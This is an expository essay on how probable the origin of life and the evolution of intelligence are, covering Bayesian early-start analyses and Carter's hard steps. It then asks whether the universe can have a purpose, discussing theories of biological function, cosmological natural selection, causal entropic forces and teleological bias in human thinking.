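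The answer depends mainly on the temperature at which the civilisation gives off its heat. At 300 K, about room temperature, it would need around nine trillion years. Both figures also include all the entropy from the starlight, although dust and cold planets would turn some of that light into low-temperature heat even without the civilisation.

If the universe always followed the path that produced the most entropy, matter would fall into black holes long before it formed cells. Most matter doesn't, because it is too far from a black hole or is moving too fast sideways to fall in. Life also has to be reachable, but the obstacles to it are chemical. How likely life was on the early Earth depends on which molecules were present, how quickly they reacted, and how many improbable steps separated them from the first thing that could copy itself.

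## How likely are the origin of life and the evolution of intelligence?

Nobody knows enough about the early Earth's chemistry to calculate how likely life was to begin, so some researchers have tried to estimate it from how soon life appeared. The Earth had oceans about 4.4 billion years ago, and microbes were building layered mounds by 3.7 billion years ago at the latest. Such an early start seems to suggest that life begins easily.

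### What an early start can show

This reasoning does not account for a selection effect. Evolution took about four billion years to get from the first cells to humans. If it usually takes that long, planets where life began late have no intelligent observers yet, so anyone who studies the history of their own planet will find that life began early there, however rarely life begins.

Spiegel and Turner (2011), in *Bayesian analysis of the astrobiological implications of life's early emergence on Earth*, calculated how much evidence is left once we allow for this. They suppose that life starts at a constant average rate, λ, for as long as a planet is suitable. Let a be the time between the Earth becoming suitable and the first evidence of life. Let b be the longest that life could have taken to appear and still left time for observers to evolve by now. Given that life appeared within b, the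 probability that it appeared within a is

(1 − e^(−λa))/(1 − e^(−λb)).

If λ is very high, this probability is close to 1, because life almost always starts at once. If λ is very low, it is close to a/b, because a single rare event is equally likely to happen at any point in the period. An early start therefore favours a very high rate over a very low one by at most a factor of b/a.

In Spiegel and Turner's optimistic case, a is 0.2 billion years and b is 3 billion, so the factor is 15. In a conservative case, a is 0.8 billion years, when life left its first traces, and b is only 0.9 billion because evolution takes so long to produce observers. The factor is then about 1.1, which is almost no evidence.

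Turning such a factor into a probability requires a prior, a judgement of how likely each rate was before looking at the date. Spiegel and Turner tried three. The rate is probably high if every rate up to some maximum is equally likely, and probably low if every average waiting time is equally likely, and the date hardly changes either result. The date matters more under the third prior, in which every order of magnitude is equally likely. With rates between 0.001 and 1,000 per billion years, the date lowers the probability that the rate is below 1 from 50% to about 12% in the optimistic case.

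In *The Implications of the Early Formation of Life on Earth*, Brewer (2008) called life's early start on Earth "far from conclusive" evidence that life is common. He found that Lineweaver and Davis's more hopeful conclusion from 2002 came largely from a prior that unintentionally favoured high rates.

### Kipping's odds

The astronomer David Kipping reduced the role of the prior by comparing just two scenarios, in which life typically starts quickly or slowly relative to the Earth's habitable lifetime. Spiegel and Turner had assumed particular values for the time that intelligence takes to evolve, while Kipping treated it as unknown too. The odds in favour of a quick start are lowest if intelligence evolves very slowly. In that case they are

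T/(2t),

where T is how long the Earth stays habitable for complex life, about 5.3 billion years, and t is the time before the first evidence of life. A longer formula applies when t is large.

The first and third rows below come from *An Objective Bayesian Analysis of Life's Early Start and Our Late Arrival* (Kipping, 2020), and the others come from *Strong Evidence That Abiogenesis Is a Rapid Process on Earth Analogs* (Kipping, 2025). LUCA is the last universal common ancestor of everything now alive. Biologists date it by comparing genes and calibrating the result with fossils.

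| Evidence of life | Age in billions of years | Minimum odds for a quick start |
|---|---|---|
| Microfossils in Australia | 3.465 | 2.8 to 1 |
| Layered mounds in Greenland | 3.7 | 3.8 to 1 |
| Carbon in a zircon crystal | 4.1 | 8.7 to 1 |
| Genetic date for LUCA | 4.2 | 13 to 1 |

Statisticians often call odds above 10 to 1 "strong evidence", and only the LUCA date gives odds that high. With that date, the odds stay above 10 to 1 however long the Earth remains habitable. But the date is uncertain by about a hundred million years either way, and if LUCA lived 4.1 billion years ago, the odds fall to 8.7 to 1. Kipping notes that the date is recent and may not hold up.

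The odds also measure only the strength of the evidence. Someone who initially thinks a slow start is 1,000 times more likely than a quick one should still think it about 77 times more likely after learning the LUCA date. And even if life starts quickly in conditions like the early Earth's, those conditions may be rare.

Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, explain why Brewer and Kipping had used different formulas. Brewer's formula treats our late arrival as something we already know, while Kipping's counts it as part of the evidence. Both formulas are correct, and life's early start is still consistent with a low rate of origin. A 2026 paper, *Cometary impacts an unlikely pathway towards the origins of life on Earth*, uses rates from 0.001 to 1,000 origins per billion years. At the lowest rate, a planet that stays suitable for five billion years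 has a 0.5% chance of life, while at the highest, life starts after about a million years on average.

A second, independent origin of life, on Mars for example, would be much better evidence of how likely life is to arise than a more precise date for its origin on Earth. Spiegel and Turner think a single case would be enough to show that life is not extremely rare.

### Could chemistry have assembled a cell in time?

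Endres (2025), in *The unreasonable likelihood of being*, starts from the amount of information in a simple cell and asks whether chemistry could have accumulated it in the time available. The condition is

ηH/D ≥ I/T.

On the right, I is the information in the first cell and T is the time available, so I/T is the slowest rate that would have been enough. On the left, H is the information in the surrounding molecules, η is the share of that information that ends up in something useful, and D is how long a molecule lasts before it breaks down.

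Endres puts I at about a billion bits. A minimal genome of 500 genes, each with 1,000 letters at 2 bits a letter, contributes a million bits. The shapes of proteins might add up to 100 million. Most of the total describes the cell's chemical processes, which Endres estimates from the compressed size of a computer simulation of the bacterium *Mycoplasma genitalium*. Spread over 500 million years, a billion bits is about 2 bits a year. If the surrounding molecules hold ten million bits and last about a day, the left-hand side is about 100 bits a second when η is 1. Endres concludes that life could have formed in time even if η were as low as one in a hundred million.

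The margin is enormous, but nobody has measured η, which Endres calls a "fudge factor". It has to cover every way a molecule can fail to help, such as breaking, pointing the wrong way or having nothing to attach to. If η were one in a trillion, the same calculation would give far too little time. Oddly, because D is in the denominator, the condition also becomes easier to meet when molecules break down faster, though in practice that would make information harder to keep. For the formula to make sense, η would have to fall sharply as D fell.

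The estimate of I may be much too high, since the first cell was probably far simpler than a modern bacterium. Endres suggests that a network of about 10,000 interacting components could respond to its surroundings in complex ways, and that at 10 bits per component it would need only 100,000 bits.

Two bits a year is enough only if no information is lost along the way. Endres also considers a random walk, in which information accumulates for a time but may be lost again when the process changes direction. If steady progress would take a time T and each run in one direction lasts a time τ, the random walk takes about T²/(2τ). With T at 500 million years and runs of one year, this is about 10¹⁷ years, roughly ten million times the age of the universe. To finish within 500 million years, each run would have to last 250 million years.

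That figure assumes that the random walk moves at 2 bits a year, the slowest speed that would be enough if there were no setbacks. A walk that moves ten times as fast needs runs only a hundredth as long. At 0.01 bits a second, only a ten-thousandth of Endres's upper figure, runs of about four days would be enough. Whether random chemistry had time to make a cell therefore depends on its speed as well as its persistence, and both are unknown.

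Endres thinks that something, such as compartments or sets of molecules that help to make one another, must have protected early gains before natural selection could. The paper also leaves open the speculative possibility that another civilisation seeded the Earth. That would not help the argument about observers, because the other civilisation would also need an origin.

### Contingency and convergence

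The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould argued in *Wonderful Life* (1989) that whether life leads to intelligence depends on accidents. His main evidence was the Burgess Shale in Canada, where fossils about 500 million years old include many animals with strange body plans. Only some of these lineages survived, and Gould saw nothing in their anatomy that would have let anyone predict which. *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare* (Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues, 2021) quotes his conclusion that if we replayed the "tape of life", the chance of "anything like human intelligence" would become vanishingly small.

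The biologist Ernst Mayr argued more simply that only one of roughly 50 billion species on Earth had evolved such intelligence. Carl Sagan replied that if many paths lead to intelligence, evolution can be likely to take one of them even if each is very unlikely.

Simon Conway Morris, who had studied the Burgess Shale fossils, came to disagree with Gould. Several of the strangest animals turned out to be related to living groups. In *Life's Solution* (2003), Conway Morris collected examples of convergence, in which separate lineages arrive at similar solutions, and argued that something like human beings was close to inevitable once evolution was under way. Octopuses and vertebrates, for example, separately evolved eyes with a lens and a retina. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2024) reports that image-forming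 eyes may have evolved about 40 times, and that octopuses use tools although their last common ancestor with mammals was probably a tiny marine worm.

Convergence is good evidence that problem-solving evolves fairly readily in animals. It is weaker evidence about technology, which has one known origin, and Lineweaver has pointed out that the fossil record shows no convergence on human-like intelligence. The examples also aren't fully independent. Animals with eyes inherited similar light-sensitive proteins from a common ancestor, so 40 origins of eyes on Earth don't show that eyes would evolve on a planet whose life lacked those proteins. We also can't infer from convergence among animals how often animals evolve or how often life begins. Conway Morris subtitled his book *Inevitable Humans in a Lonely Universe* because he thought life might hardly ever begin.

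Richard Lenski's long-running experiment with the bacterium *E. coli* is the closest anyone has come to rerunning evolution from the same starting point. Lenski started twelve populations from almost identical cells in 1988. All twelve adapted to life in a flask in similar ways, growing faster and developing larger cells. But only one evolved to feed on citrate in the presence of oxygen, after about 31,000 generations, though every flask contained citrate. Zachary Blount and Lenski then restarted this population from samples frozen at different times. Citrate feeding evolved again in a few cases, mostly from the later samples, so earlier mutations had apparently made it more likely. Other microbiologists have since produced citrate feeding much faster by selecting for it more strongly.

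In these experiments, gradual improvement was repeatable, while a new ability depended on a population's history and on how strongly selection favoured it. If intelligence is more like the ability to feed on citrate than like faster growth, a rerun of evolution could easily fail to produce it, but experiments on bacteria can't show which of the two it resembles.

### Carter's hard steps

In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter noted that observers had appeared on Earth about halfway through the Sun's ten-billion-year life. Evolution and the burning of hydrogen in stars have little to do with each other, so it would be a coincidence if they typically took about the same time. If evolution typically produced observers much faster, we should have appeared when the Sun was young. Carter concluded that evolution typically takes much longer to produce observers than a star lasts, so most planets never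 produce them, and those that do tend to produce them late.

In *Five or six step scenario for evolution?*, Carter (2007) calls a step hard if it would happen eventually but probably not in the time available. Carter gives the example of throwing two sixes in a row, which is almost certain in three hundred throws of a die but has only about a 24% chance in a dozen.

Suppose that n hard steps have to happen in order within a period τ. Usually they don't all happen. In the rare cases where they do, their times are like n points scattered at random along a line of length τ. On average the points divide the line into n + 1 equal parts, so the expected gap between one step and the next is

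τ/(n + 1).

The expected time left after the last step is the same. Carter originally took τ to be ten billion years, with about five billion left, which suggests one hard step or perhaps two. Later climate models implied that the brightening Sun would make the Earth too hot in about one billion years. If τ is six billion years and one billion are left, n = 5. Carter thought anything from four to eight was reasonable, and slightly preferred six if life began on Mars and reached the Earth later.

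With six steps, the expected gap is 6/7 of a billion years, or about 860 million years. The table compares the expected times with rough dates for the steps Carter suggested, in billions of years after the Earth formed.

| Suggested step | Expected | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Origin of life | 0.9 | Before 0.8 |
| Cyanobacteria, which release oxygen | 1.7 | About 1.0 |
| Cells with nuclei | 2.6 | 2.0 to 2.7 |
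| Sexual reproduction | 3.4 | 3.3 |
| Animals | 4.3 | 3.9 |
| Human civilisation | 5.1 | 4.5 |

Quite different lists of steps would fit the dates about as well, because in this model the actual times typically differ from the expected ones by 700 million to a billion years. According to Snyder-Beattie and colleagues, other researchers have preferred four steps, and models with as many as twelve are compatible with the dates.

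The formula also doesn't include how difficult the steps are. A step that takes a hundred billion years on average and one that takes 10³⁰ years lead to the same timing on the few planets where they occur. Timing can therefore suggest that intelligence is rare, but we can't use it to estimate how rare.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues turned Carter's argument into a Bayesian one, using the dates when life, complex cells, sex and intelligence first appeared. They gave every order of magnitude of expected waiting time the same prior probability and found that the expected waits probably exceed the Earth's lifetime, perhaps by many orders of magnitude. The dates fit all extremely long waits about equally well, so the result depends heavily on the longest wait that the prior allows. Kipping's 2020 analysis treats everything between the first life and intelligence as a single step, and it gives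 odds of only 3 to 2 in favour of intelligence being rare.

### Did the environment set the pace?

Carter said it was hard to think of a reason for observers to be greatly delayed if they were easy to evolve. Mills and colleagues reply that a lack of oxygen is one such reason. The air had almost no oxygen for roughly the first half of the Earth's history. Oxygen became a permanent part of the atmosphere between 2.4 and 2.2 billion years ago and reached about its present level only around 400 million years ago. People can't live permanently with less than about half of today's level, and an open fire needs nearly 90% of it. For the first 91% of its history, the Earth was therefore unsuitable for a civilisation that uses fire.

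If the period begins when oxygen reached its modern level, it lasts perhaps 1.4 billion years, and humans appeared about 0.4 billion years into it. That is early, and explaining this timing requires no hard steps.

This explanation still has to account for the fact that each of the usual candidates seems to have happened only once. Mills and colleagues offer three reasons why an event might look unique without being improbable:

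- Other lineages may have taken the same step and died out. The ancestors of plants acquired their photosynthetic structures by absorbing bacteria more than a billion years ago. An amoeba called *Paulinella* did something similar about 100 million years ago, but only three photosynthetic species of it are known, compared with more than 500,000 species of land plants. If it had lived and died out a billion years ago, we would probably never have heard of it.
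- The first lineage to take a step may fill the available niches and leave no room for another.
- Success may destroy the conditions that made the step possible. Life probably began without oxygen, and its descendants then filled the air with it.

Bains and Schulze-Makuch (2016), in *The Cosmic Zoo*, call the last of these "pulling up the ladder". They argue that complex life is nearly inevitable once life exists, but that we can't tell from only one example whether the Earth was lucky to have life at all.

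Evolution experiments give the environmental explanation some support. Mills and colleagues cite work in which clusters of yeast became much larger with no oxygen and with 72% of today's level, but stayed small at 27%. A small amount of oxygen might therefore have delayed the evolution of large organisms for a long time. The single-celled ancestors of animals differed from yeast, though, and may have been able to move oxygen-rich water through their colonies.

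Carter had suggested in 2007 that the rise of oxygen was itself a hard step, or the result of one. Living things produced the oxygen, so if the evolution of oxygen-producing photosynthesis was improbable, so was everything that needed oxygen. Mills and colleagues accept that a version of Carter's model survives if the rise of oxygen was unlikely, and they don't claim to have refuted it. They propose a test. If many old Earth-like planets have oxygen-rich atmospheres, the steps that lead to oxygen are not hard. If many have signs of life but hardly any have oxygen, at least one of those steps is probably hard.

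Prokopenko, Ay and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution*, return to something close to Carter's original pair of hard steps, the genetic code and symbolic language. A cell needs molecular machinery to read its genes, but the genes contain the instructions for building that machinery, so both have to develop together. They use game theory to argue that only a narrow range of evolutionary paths leads through such a bottleneck. They present this as a conjecture and don't estimate how many lineages would get through.

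### A law of increasing functional information

If there were a general law that made nature more complex, we might not need to know the history of each step. In 2023 Michael Wong, Robert Hazen and colleagues proposed one. It uses a measure called functional information,

−log₂ F,

where F is the fraction of all possible arrangements that perform a given function at least as well as the one in question. If one RNA sequence in a thousand can bind a certain molecule at a given strength, binding it that strongly takes about 10 bits. If only one in a million can, it takes about 20. The proposed law is that functional information increases in any system in which many different arrangements undergo selection for one or more functions. "Function" has a broad meaning here. For a mineral, lasting a long time counts as one, so Wong and colleagues apply the law to lifeless matter as well as to organisms.

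Walker (2026), in *Metrology of Complexity*, objects that functional information can be calculated only in very special cases, because one has to know the function in advance and count all the arrangements that might have performed it. Atoms of four common elements could form an estimated 10⁶⁰ molecules of up to 30 atoms, and nobody can test what they all do. Walker prefers the assembly index, the smallest number of joining steps needed to build a molecule from its parts. Chemists can measure it without knowing what the molecule does. In the samples tested so far, only living things produced molecules with an index above about 15. ATP, which cells use as fuel, has an index of 21.

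In 2024 Hazen and Wong applied their own measure, functional information, to minerals. They found that it rose as the Earth's minerals diversified, because the number of conceivable combinations of elements grew faster than the number of stable minerals. This agrees with their law, but a planet's minerals can diversify without producing life.

The law also depends on which function selection favours. Fish that have lived in dark caves for many generations often lose their eyes, so their functional information for seeing falls while they become better suited to the caves. Even if the law is true, it implies more intelligence only where selection favours intelligence. Gould and Conway Morris disagreed about how often that happens.

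### Is there a trend towards intelligence?

The most complex organisms alive today are far more complex than any that lived three billion years ago. This could mean that evolution favours complexity, but Gould pointed out in *Full House* (1996) that the increase could also happen without such a bias. Life began about as simple as it could be, so it could become more complex but not simpler.

A random walk shows how this works. Suppose each lineage starts at the minimum complexity and moves one unit up or down at each step with equal probability, except that a lineage at the minimum can only move up. After 100 steps, the average lineage is about 8 units above the minimum, and after 400 steps about 16. The average keeps rising even though steps up and down are equally likely everywhere above the minimum. After 100 steps, roughly one lineage in 1.8 million is 50 or more units up, and its members,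 if they could think, might well suppose that the process had been directed towards producing them.

Biologists can test whether evolution is biased towards complexity, or whether lineages merely spread away from the minimum, by looking at lineages already well above that minimum. If there is a bias, their descendants should gain complexity more often than they lose it. The palaeontologist Dan McShea compared the backbones of mammals with those of their ancestors and found no general tendency towards greater complexity. Most living things are still microbes, and some lineages have become simpler. Tapeworms have lost their guts, and many single-celled organisms have lost their ancestors' ability to use oxygen.

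Some lineages may still be biased towards complexity, for instance where predators and prey keep improving in response to each other. But a bias towards complexity is not the same as a bias towards intelligence, since an oak is very complex and has no brain.

### Multiplying the links

Brewer and colleagues express the fraction of planets with observers as the fraction with life, multiplied by the fraction of those that go on to develop complex cells, and so on up to intelligence. Intelligence can be unlikely even if every step towards it is likely. If there are ten steps, and each is 80% likely once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of completing all ten is only 11%.

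Kipping's odds favour life starting quickly on planets like the early Earth, and convergence suggests that animals often evolve some problem-solving ability. Carter and Mills disagree about the steps in between, from the first cells to animals. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues report that published estimates for the origin of life and for the later evolution of complex life and intelligence each span about 100 orders of magnitude.

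The argument about observers only requires them to be likely somewhere, not on any given planet. If each of the five links has a probability of one in a thousand, the chance of observers on a suitable planet is 10⁻¹⁵, and about ten million of 10²² such planets should have them. If each link has a probability of one in a million, the chance per planet is 10⁻³⁰, and the odds are a hundred million to one against there being observers on any of them. Nothing we know about the links rules out either case.

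An infinite universe with endlessly varied starting conditions would almost certainly contain observers even at the lower figure. But it would also contain every other arrangement of matter with a fixed chance of arising, however small, so the existence of observers would not show that its laws favour them.

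## When is an explanation also a purpose?

Even if the laws of nature made observers certain, it wouldn't follow that producing observers is the universe's purpose. A causal explanation identifies what brought something about, while a purposive one identifies what it is for. Suppose an open window is cooling a room. If someone opened it because they were hot, the window is open because opening it cools the room, so it is open in order to cool the room. If the wind blew it open, the room cools just as fast, but that effect doesn't explain why the window is open.

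This suggests that something is for a certain effect only if its tendency to produce that effect helps explain why it exists or happens. Reliably producing the effect isn't enough. This test doesn't require the future to cause the past. The room cools only after the window opens, but the person opened the window because they already expected the room to cool. Where there is no person, something else that comes first has to take the place of the expectation.

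### From Aristotle to Darwin

Aristotle thought that a full explanation of a thing should include its "final cause", the end it serves. Plato also explained nature by purposes, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* (1996) distinguishes his view from Aristotle's. In Plato's *Timaeus*, a divine craftsman makes the world, so its purposes come from outside. For Aristotle, an organism's end is part of its own nature, as when an acorn grows into an oak. If nobody made the universe, any purpose it has would need to be of Aristotle's kind.

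In 1802 William Paley argued that organisms suit their surroundings because a benevolent creator designed them. His is the best-known version of an explanation closer to Plato's. Darwin's theory of natural selection explained the same fit by the organisms' history instead of a creator's foresight. White winter fur hides Arctic hares against snow, and they have it because ancestors that were harder to see left more young.

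Scholars disagree about whether Darwin removed purpose from biology or gave it a scientific basis. Darwin wrote of "final causes" throughout his life. Biologists still say that the heart is for pumping blood, and philosophers have tried to work out what makes this true.

### What makes a heart *for* pumping?

A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping sound, so an account of function has to explain why only the pumping counts as its function. Most philosophers also want such an account to allow for malfunction, since a heart that can't pump properly is defective.

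In 1961 Ernest Nagel tried to explain functions without appealing to purpose. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Role Theories of Functional Explanation*, he took "the heart has the function of pumping blood" to mean that organisms with a circulation pump blood only if they have a heart. This analysis is too broad because it treats a function as a necessary condition. For example, people can fall off ladders only if there is gravity, but making them fall isn't gravity's function.

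In *Functions* (1993), Godfrey-Smith credits Larry Wright with changing the direction of the debate in 1973. On Wright's account, the function of X is Z if X is there because it does Z, and Z is a result of X's being there. Pumping is therefore a function of hearts, and thumping isn't, because hearts are there because they pump. Christopher Boorse objected with a counterexample in which a scientist notices a break in a hose carrying chlorine, but passes out from the gas before fixing it. The break is still there because it lets out gas, but letting out gas isn't its function.

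On Wright's account, the universe would be for observers if it existed because it produces them. Wheeler's participatory universe would meet this condition, because its observers help to bring about the universe that produced them. Without such a link, the universe doesn't meet the condition, because observers appeared billions of years after the Big Bang, too late to help bring it about.

Ruth Millikan's *In Defense of Proper Functions* avoids the problem with the hose by requiring a history of copying. On this account, a device may have a function that it can't perform. A malformed heart is still for pumping, since it descends from hearts that survived and were passed on because they pumped. As far as we know, the universe has no ancestors and had no rivals, so if it had stayed lifeless, it would not have malfunctioned, because it would not have descended from universes that persisted by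 producing observers.

Cummins, in *Functional analysis*, uses functions to explain how a system does what it does, not why its parts are there. Freshwater protozoans have a small organ, the contractile vacuole, that pumps out excess water and keeps them from bursting. Some marine protozoans have the organ too, although they don't have this problem. Cummins concludes that an organism has the organ because of its genes, whatever the organ does. Defenders of Wright's approach can reply that selection explains why those genes spread.

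Parts of the universe can easily have functions by Cummins's standard. Stars have one function in an account of how the universe comes to contain observers, because they make carbon, and another in an account of how it comes to contain black holes, because some of them collapse. We choose which capacity to explain, and neither choice shows what the stars are there for. The universe as a whole has no function by this standard, because we know of no larger system that contains it.

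The biologist Colin Pittendrigh introduced the word "teleonomic" in 1958 for goal-directed living systems, to avoid suggesting Aristotle's final causes. Ernst Mayr later restricted it to behaviour guided by a stored programme, such as the one in an organism's DNA. A young bird can migrate south without knowing where it is going, because it inherits a programme that responds to shorter days. Mayr used "teleomatic" for processes that reach an end simply by following physical laws, such as a stone falling to the ground. Calling the laws of nature the universe's programme would erase this distinction, because the stone would then be following a programme too.

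Other philosophers say a part's function is what it contributes to maintaining the system that maintains it. The heart, for example, supplies the body with oxygen, and the body keeps the heart alive. The universe sustains observers but doesn't seem to depend on them, since the stars would keep shining if every observer died.

All these accounts explain purposes in terms of something else. Thomas Nagel and Philip Goff instead propose that a direction towards certain ends may be a basic feature of nature.

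### From a ball in a bowl to the end of the universe

A ball released anywhere on the side of a smooth bowl ends up at the bottom. Its motion at each moment depends only on its current speed and the forces acting on it, though it may look as if it is seeking the bottom. If the bowl has a dent halfway down, the ball may settle there instead, without having failed at anything.

A thermostat set to 20 degrees compares the room's temperature with its setting and turns on the heating if the room is too cold. If someone opens a window, it runs the heating for longer. In 1943 Norbert Wiener and his colleagues argued that goal-directed behaviour in animals and machines was this kind of control by feedback. A thermostat can also be faulty, unlike the ball. But its purpose of keeping the room at 20 degrees comes from the people who built and set it.

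The heart has a function because of its ancestry, although nobody built it. A person walking to a shop for milk has a goal in the fullest sense. If roadworks block the way, she takes another street. If the shop closed down yesterday and she hasn't heard, her plan to buy milk still explains the walk, even though the purchase will never happen.

The heat death of the universe is the state in which entropy has reached its maximum and no energy differences remain to drive anything. Quanta Magazine describes it as a "uniform, boring jumble". If physicists are right, the universe is heading toward this state much as the ball rolls to the bottom of the bowl. Nothing compares the present entropy with a target, and no earlier universes survived by reaching a heat death.

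An inevitable end is not necessarily a goal. Aristotle made a similar point in the *Physics*, where he mocked a poet for saying that a dead man had reached the end for which he was born. A goal also doesn't have to be likely to be reached. Most sperm never reach an egg, but their purpose is still to fertilise one.

The argument about observers needed the premise that a universe is for whatever its laws reliably bring about. If that were true, heat death would be a better candidate for our universe's purpose than observers. An observer has to make records, which takes usable energy, and there is none at equilibrium, so the end state contains no observers apart from rare fluctuations. A defender could say that the purpose is the earlier stage that has observers, but would have to explain why that stage counts and the much longer age of black holes doesn't.

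Physicists can also describe ordinary motion as if it had a target. When light passes from air into water, it bends so that it takes the quickest route between its starting point and its destination. Physicists can calculate the same path by following the wave forwards, without mentioning the destination. Wolfram Science's *Teleology* observes that any constraint a physical system satisfies can be regarded as a kind of purpose. If that were enough, every physical system would have a purpose, and finding one for the universe would tell us very little.

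### Giving the universe ancestors

In 1992, the physicist Lee Smolin proposed that our universe descends from earlier ones. In *The status of cosmological natural selection*, Smolin (2008) assumes that the matter in a black hole "bounces" and becomes a new expanding universe with slightly different constants of nature. Universes that make more black holes have more offspring, so after many generations almost every universe has constants near a peak in black hole production, where small changes would rarely lead to more black holes.

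The theory also offers a reason why the universe contains the ingredients of life. Many black holes form from massive stars, which are born in cold clouds of gas. In Smolin's account, carbon monoxide cools these clouds, and carbon dust and ice shield them from ultraviolet light. A universe that makes many black holes would therefore contain carbon even if nothing ever lived in it.

Gardner and Conlon (2013), in *Cosmological Natural Selection and the Purpose of the Universe*, restate the theory with an equation that George Price devised for evolutionary genetics. Let c be some feature of a universe, b the number of black holes it makes, B the average of b across all universes, and d the average difference in c between a universe and its offspring. From one generation to the next, the average of c changes by

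cov(b/B, c) + E[(b/B)d].

The first term, a covariance, measures selection, or how strongly a higher c is associated with more offspring. The second, an average, measures imperfect inheritance. Suppose one universe has c = 1 and one black hole, and another has c = 2 and three black holes. If the offspring inherit c exactly, the next generation has one universe with c = 1 and three with c = 2. The average c rises from 1.5 to 1.75, entirely because of selection.

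Neither universe had to die or compete with the other. This answers part of Vaas's criticism, in *Is there a Darwinian Evolution of the Cosmos?*, that the theory is only weakly analogous to Darwin's. Gardner and Conlon also define purpose mathematically, as the problem of finding the constants that maximise the number of black holes. They prove that selection among universes would act as if it were solving that problem, but they don't claim that such selection happens.

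If it does, the constants have a function in Millikan's sense, but it is to make black holes. Gardner and Conlon describe life as a by-product, so observers would be roughly like the thumping sound a heart makes as it pumps blood.

Other writers give observers a larger role. Michael Price (2017), in *Entropy and Selection*, argues that intelligent life is more likely than black holes to be what universes are adapted for, because it has the lowest entropy of anything known. But a perfect crystal near absolute zero has almost no entropy, and selection favours whatever gets copied, however ordered it is. ProSocial World (2016) describes proposals by Louis Crane, Edward Harrison and James Gardner in which intelligent beings help universes to reproduce. Observers would then have a function, but nobody has seen intelligent beings do this.

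Smolin's original version has difficulties of its own. Gardner and Conlon point out that no known mechanism changes the constants inside a black hole, and that a black hole's entropy, though enormous, seems too small for a new universe. Susskind objects in *Cosmic Natural Selection* that universes may also reproduce through eternal inflation, in which expanding space keeps producing new regions. By Smolin's logic, we should then expect the largest possible cosmological constant (the energy of empty space), but ours is very small.

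The theory does make predictions, including one about neutron stars, the collapsed cores of dead stars. Above a certain mass, a neutron star becomes a black hole. A lower limit means more black holes, so Smolin predicted a low limit of about 1.6 solar masses. Brown, Lee and Rho (2008), in *Kaon Condensation, Black Holes and Cosmological Natural Selection*, wrote that a neutron star of about two solar masses would put the theory in serious doubt. Astronomers then found one of 1.97 solar masses. In *A perspective on the landscape problem* (2012), Smolin argued that this did not yet refute the theory, but that better evidence soon might.

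The heaviest neutron star listed in *Cosmology of self-replicating universes in black holes* (2024) has a mass of about 2.35 ± 0.17 solar masses. That is still below the 2.5 solar masses that would cleanly refute the theory, according to Smolin's *Using neutron stars and primordial black holes to test theories* (1997). The 2024 paper accepts that the original predictions, taken at face value, have arguably failed. It defends the general idea by analogy with an experiment in which kestrels had fewer grandchildren whether eggs were added to their nests or removed. Similarly, changing a constant so that a universe produces more black holes now might lead to fewer in later generations. This may be true, but it makes the theory harder to test, because we can't observe later generations of universes.

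### Can entropy look ahead?

*Causal Entropic Forces* (Wissner-Gross and Freer, 2013) presents a harder case, in which simple objects behave as if they were keeping their options open. The paper starts from ordinary entropic forces. A stretched rubber band, for example, pulls back largely because its molecules have more possible arrangements when it is slack. Such a force equals the temperature multiplied by the rate at which entropy changes with position.

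Wissner-Gross and Freer replace the entropy of the present state with the entropy of its possible futures. Their equation is

F(X₀, τ) = T꜀ ∇S꜀(X, τ), evaluated at X = X₀.

X₀ is the present state, τ is how far into the future the calculation extends, and T꜀ sets the strength of the force. S꜀ measures the diversity of the paths that the system might take during τ, and ∇ means its rate of change with position. If eight equally likely paths lead from one position and two from a neighbouring one, S꜀ is 2.08 k at the first and 0.69 k at the second, so the force pushes the system towards the first.

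In a simulation, the force moved a particle to the centre of its box, where the walls limited its future paths least. Applied to a cart with a pole hanging from it, the force made the cart swing the pole up and balance it, because from the upright position the cart could easily swing the pole to any other angle. This worked only if the force was strong enough to lift the pole and was calculated from future paths that lasted longer than the pole needed to swing through half a circle.

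Another simulation copied a test of tool use in animals. A large disc could not fit into a tube containing a small disc, but it knocked a second small disc into the tube and freed the first small disc. In a test of cooperation, two discs in separate compartments pushed down on two handles together and pulled in an object that neither could reach alone.

The pole stands upright because being upright leaves more futures open, so its behaviour seems to pass the test for purpose. The present state determines the probabilities of the paths, so nothing travels back from the future. But the researchers added the force themselves. They chose how far ahead to consider possible paths, how strong to make the force and which objects it acted on, which in the pole experiment was only the cart.

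The second law doesn't imply any such force. A real cart obeys the law but doesn't start balancing its pole. Wissner-Gross and Freer compare their particle with one that only diffuses. The diffusing particle's average position drifts towards the centre of the box, but its most likely position stays where it started. Hewitt (2013), in *The emergence of complex behaviors through causal entropic forces*, accurately calls the physics behind the balancing pole "a modified version of thermodynamics". Simon DeDeo, who studies biological and social systems, called Wissner-Gross and Freer's paper provocative and "not science as usual" in Live Science's *Physicist Proposes New Way To Think About Intelligence*.

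Wissner-Gross and Freer suggest that real agents could estimate the force by sampling possible futures from a learned model of the world. Such an agent could act for an end, like the woman walking to the shop, but it would need to have the model first. The equation may describe how an intelligent agent behaves without explaining how matter first formed one. It is also an equation for open systems, which have surroundings, and the universe as a whole has none.

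### Why people see purpose in nature

Kant argued that people can't help understanding living things as if they had purposes. The psychologist Deborah Kelemen has found a similar tendency with lifeless things. In one of her early studies, American primary-school children often preferred to say that rocks were pointy so that animals wouldn't sit on them.

In *The human function compunction*, Kelemen and Rosset (2009) asked three groups of adults to judge explanations, one at a fast speed, one at a moderate speed and one with no time limit. The two hurried groups accepted more unjustified explanations based on purpose, such as that the sun gives off heat because warmth nurtures life. But they were no more likely than the unhurried group to accept false physical explanations, such as that hills form because floodwater freezes, which suggests that haste had not simply made them careless.

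Scientists also sometimes accept unjustified purposive explanations. Kelemen, Rottman and Seston (2012), in *Professional physical scientists display tenacious teleological tendencies*, asked 80 physical scientists to judge 100 one-sentence statements true or false. Half had just over three seconds per statement, and the rest could take as long as they liked. The hurried scientists accepted 29% of the unjustified purposive statements, while the others accepted 15%.

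In a follow-up study, humanities academics also accepted more of these statements when they had to hurry. The British Psychological Society reports that they accepted fewer than college students and no more than the scientists. Advanced education seemed to reduce the tendency, but a scientific education seemed to reduce it no more than any other. Rottman et al. (2017) repeated the test in China, where religious and philosophical traditions are very different, and found that time pressure had a similar effect.

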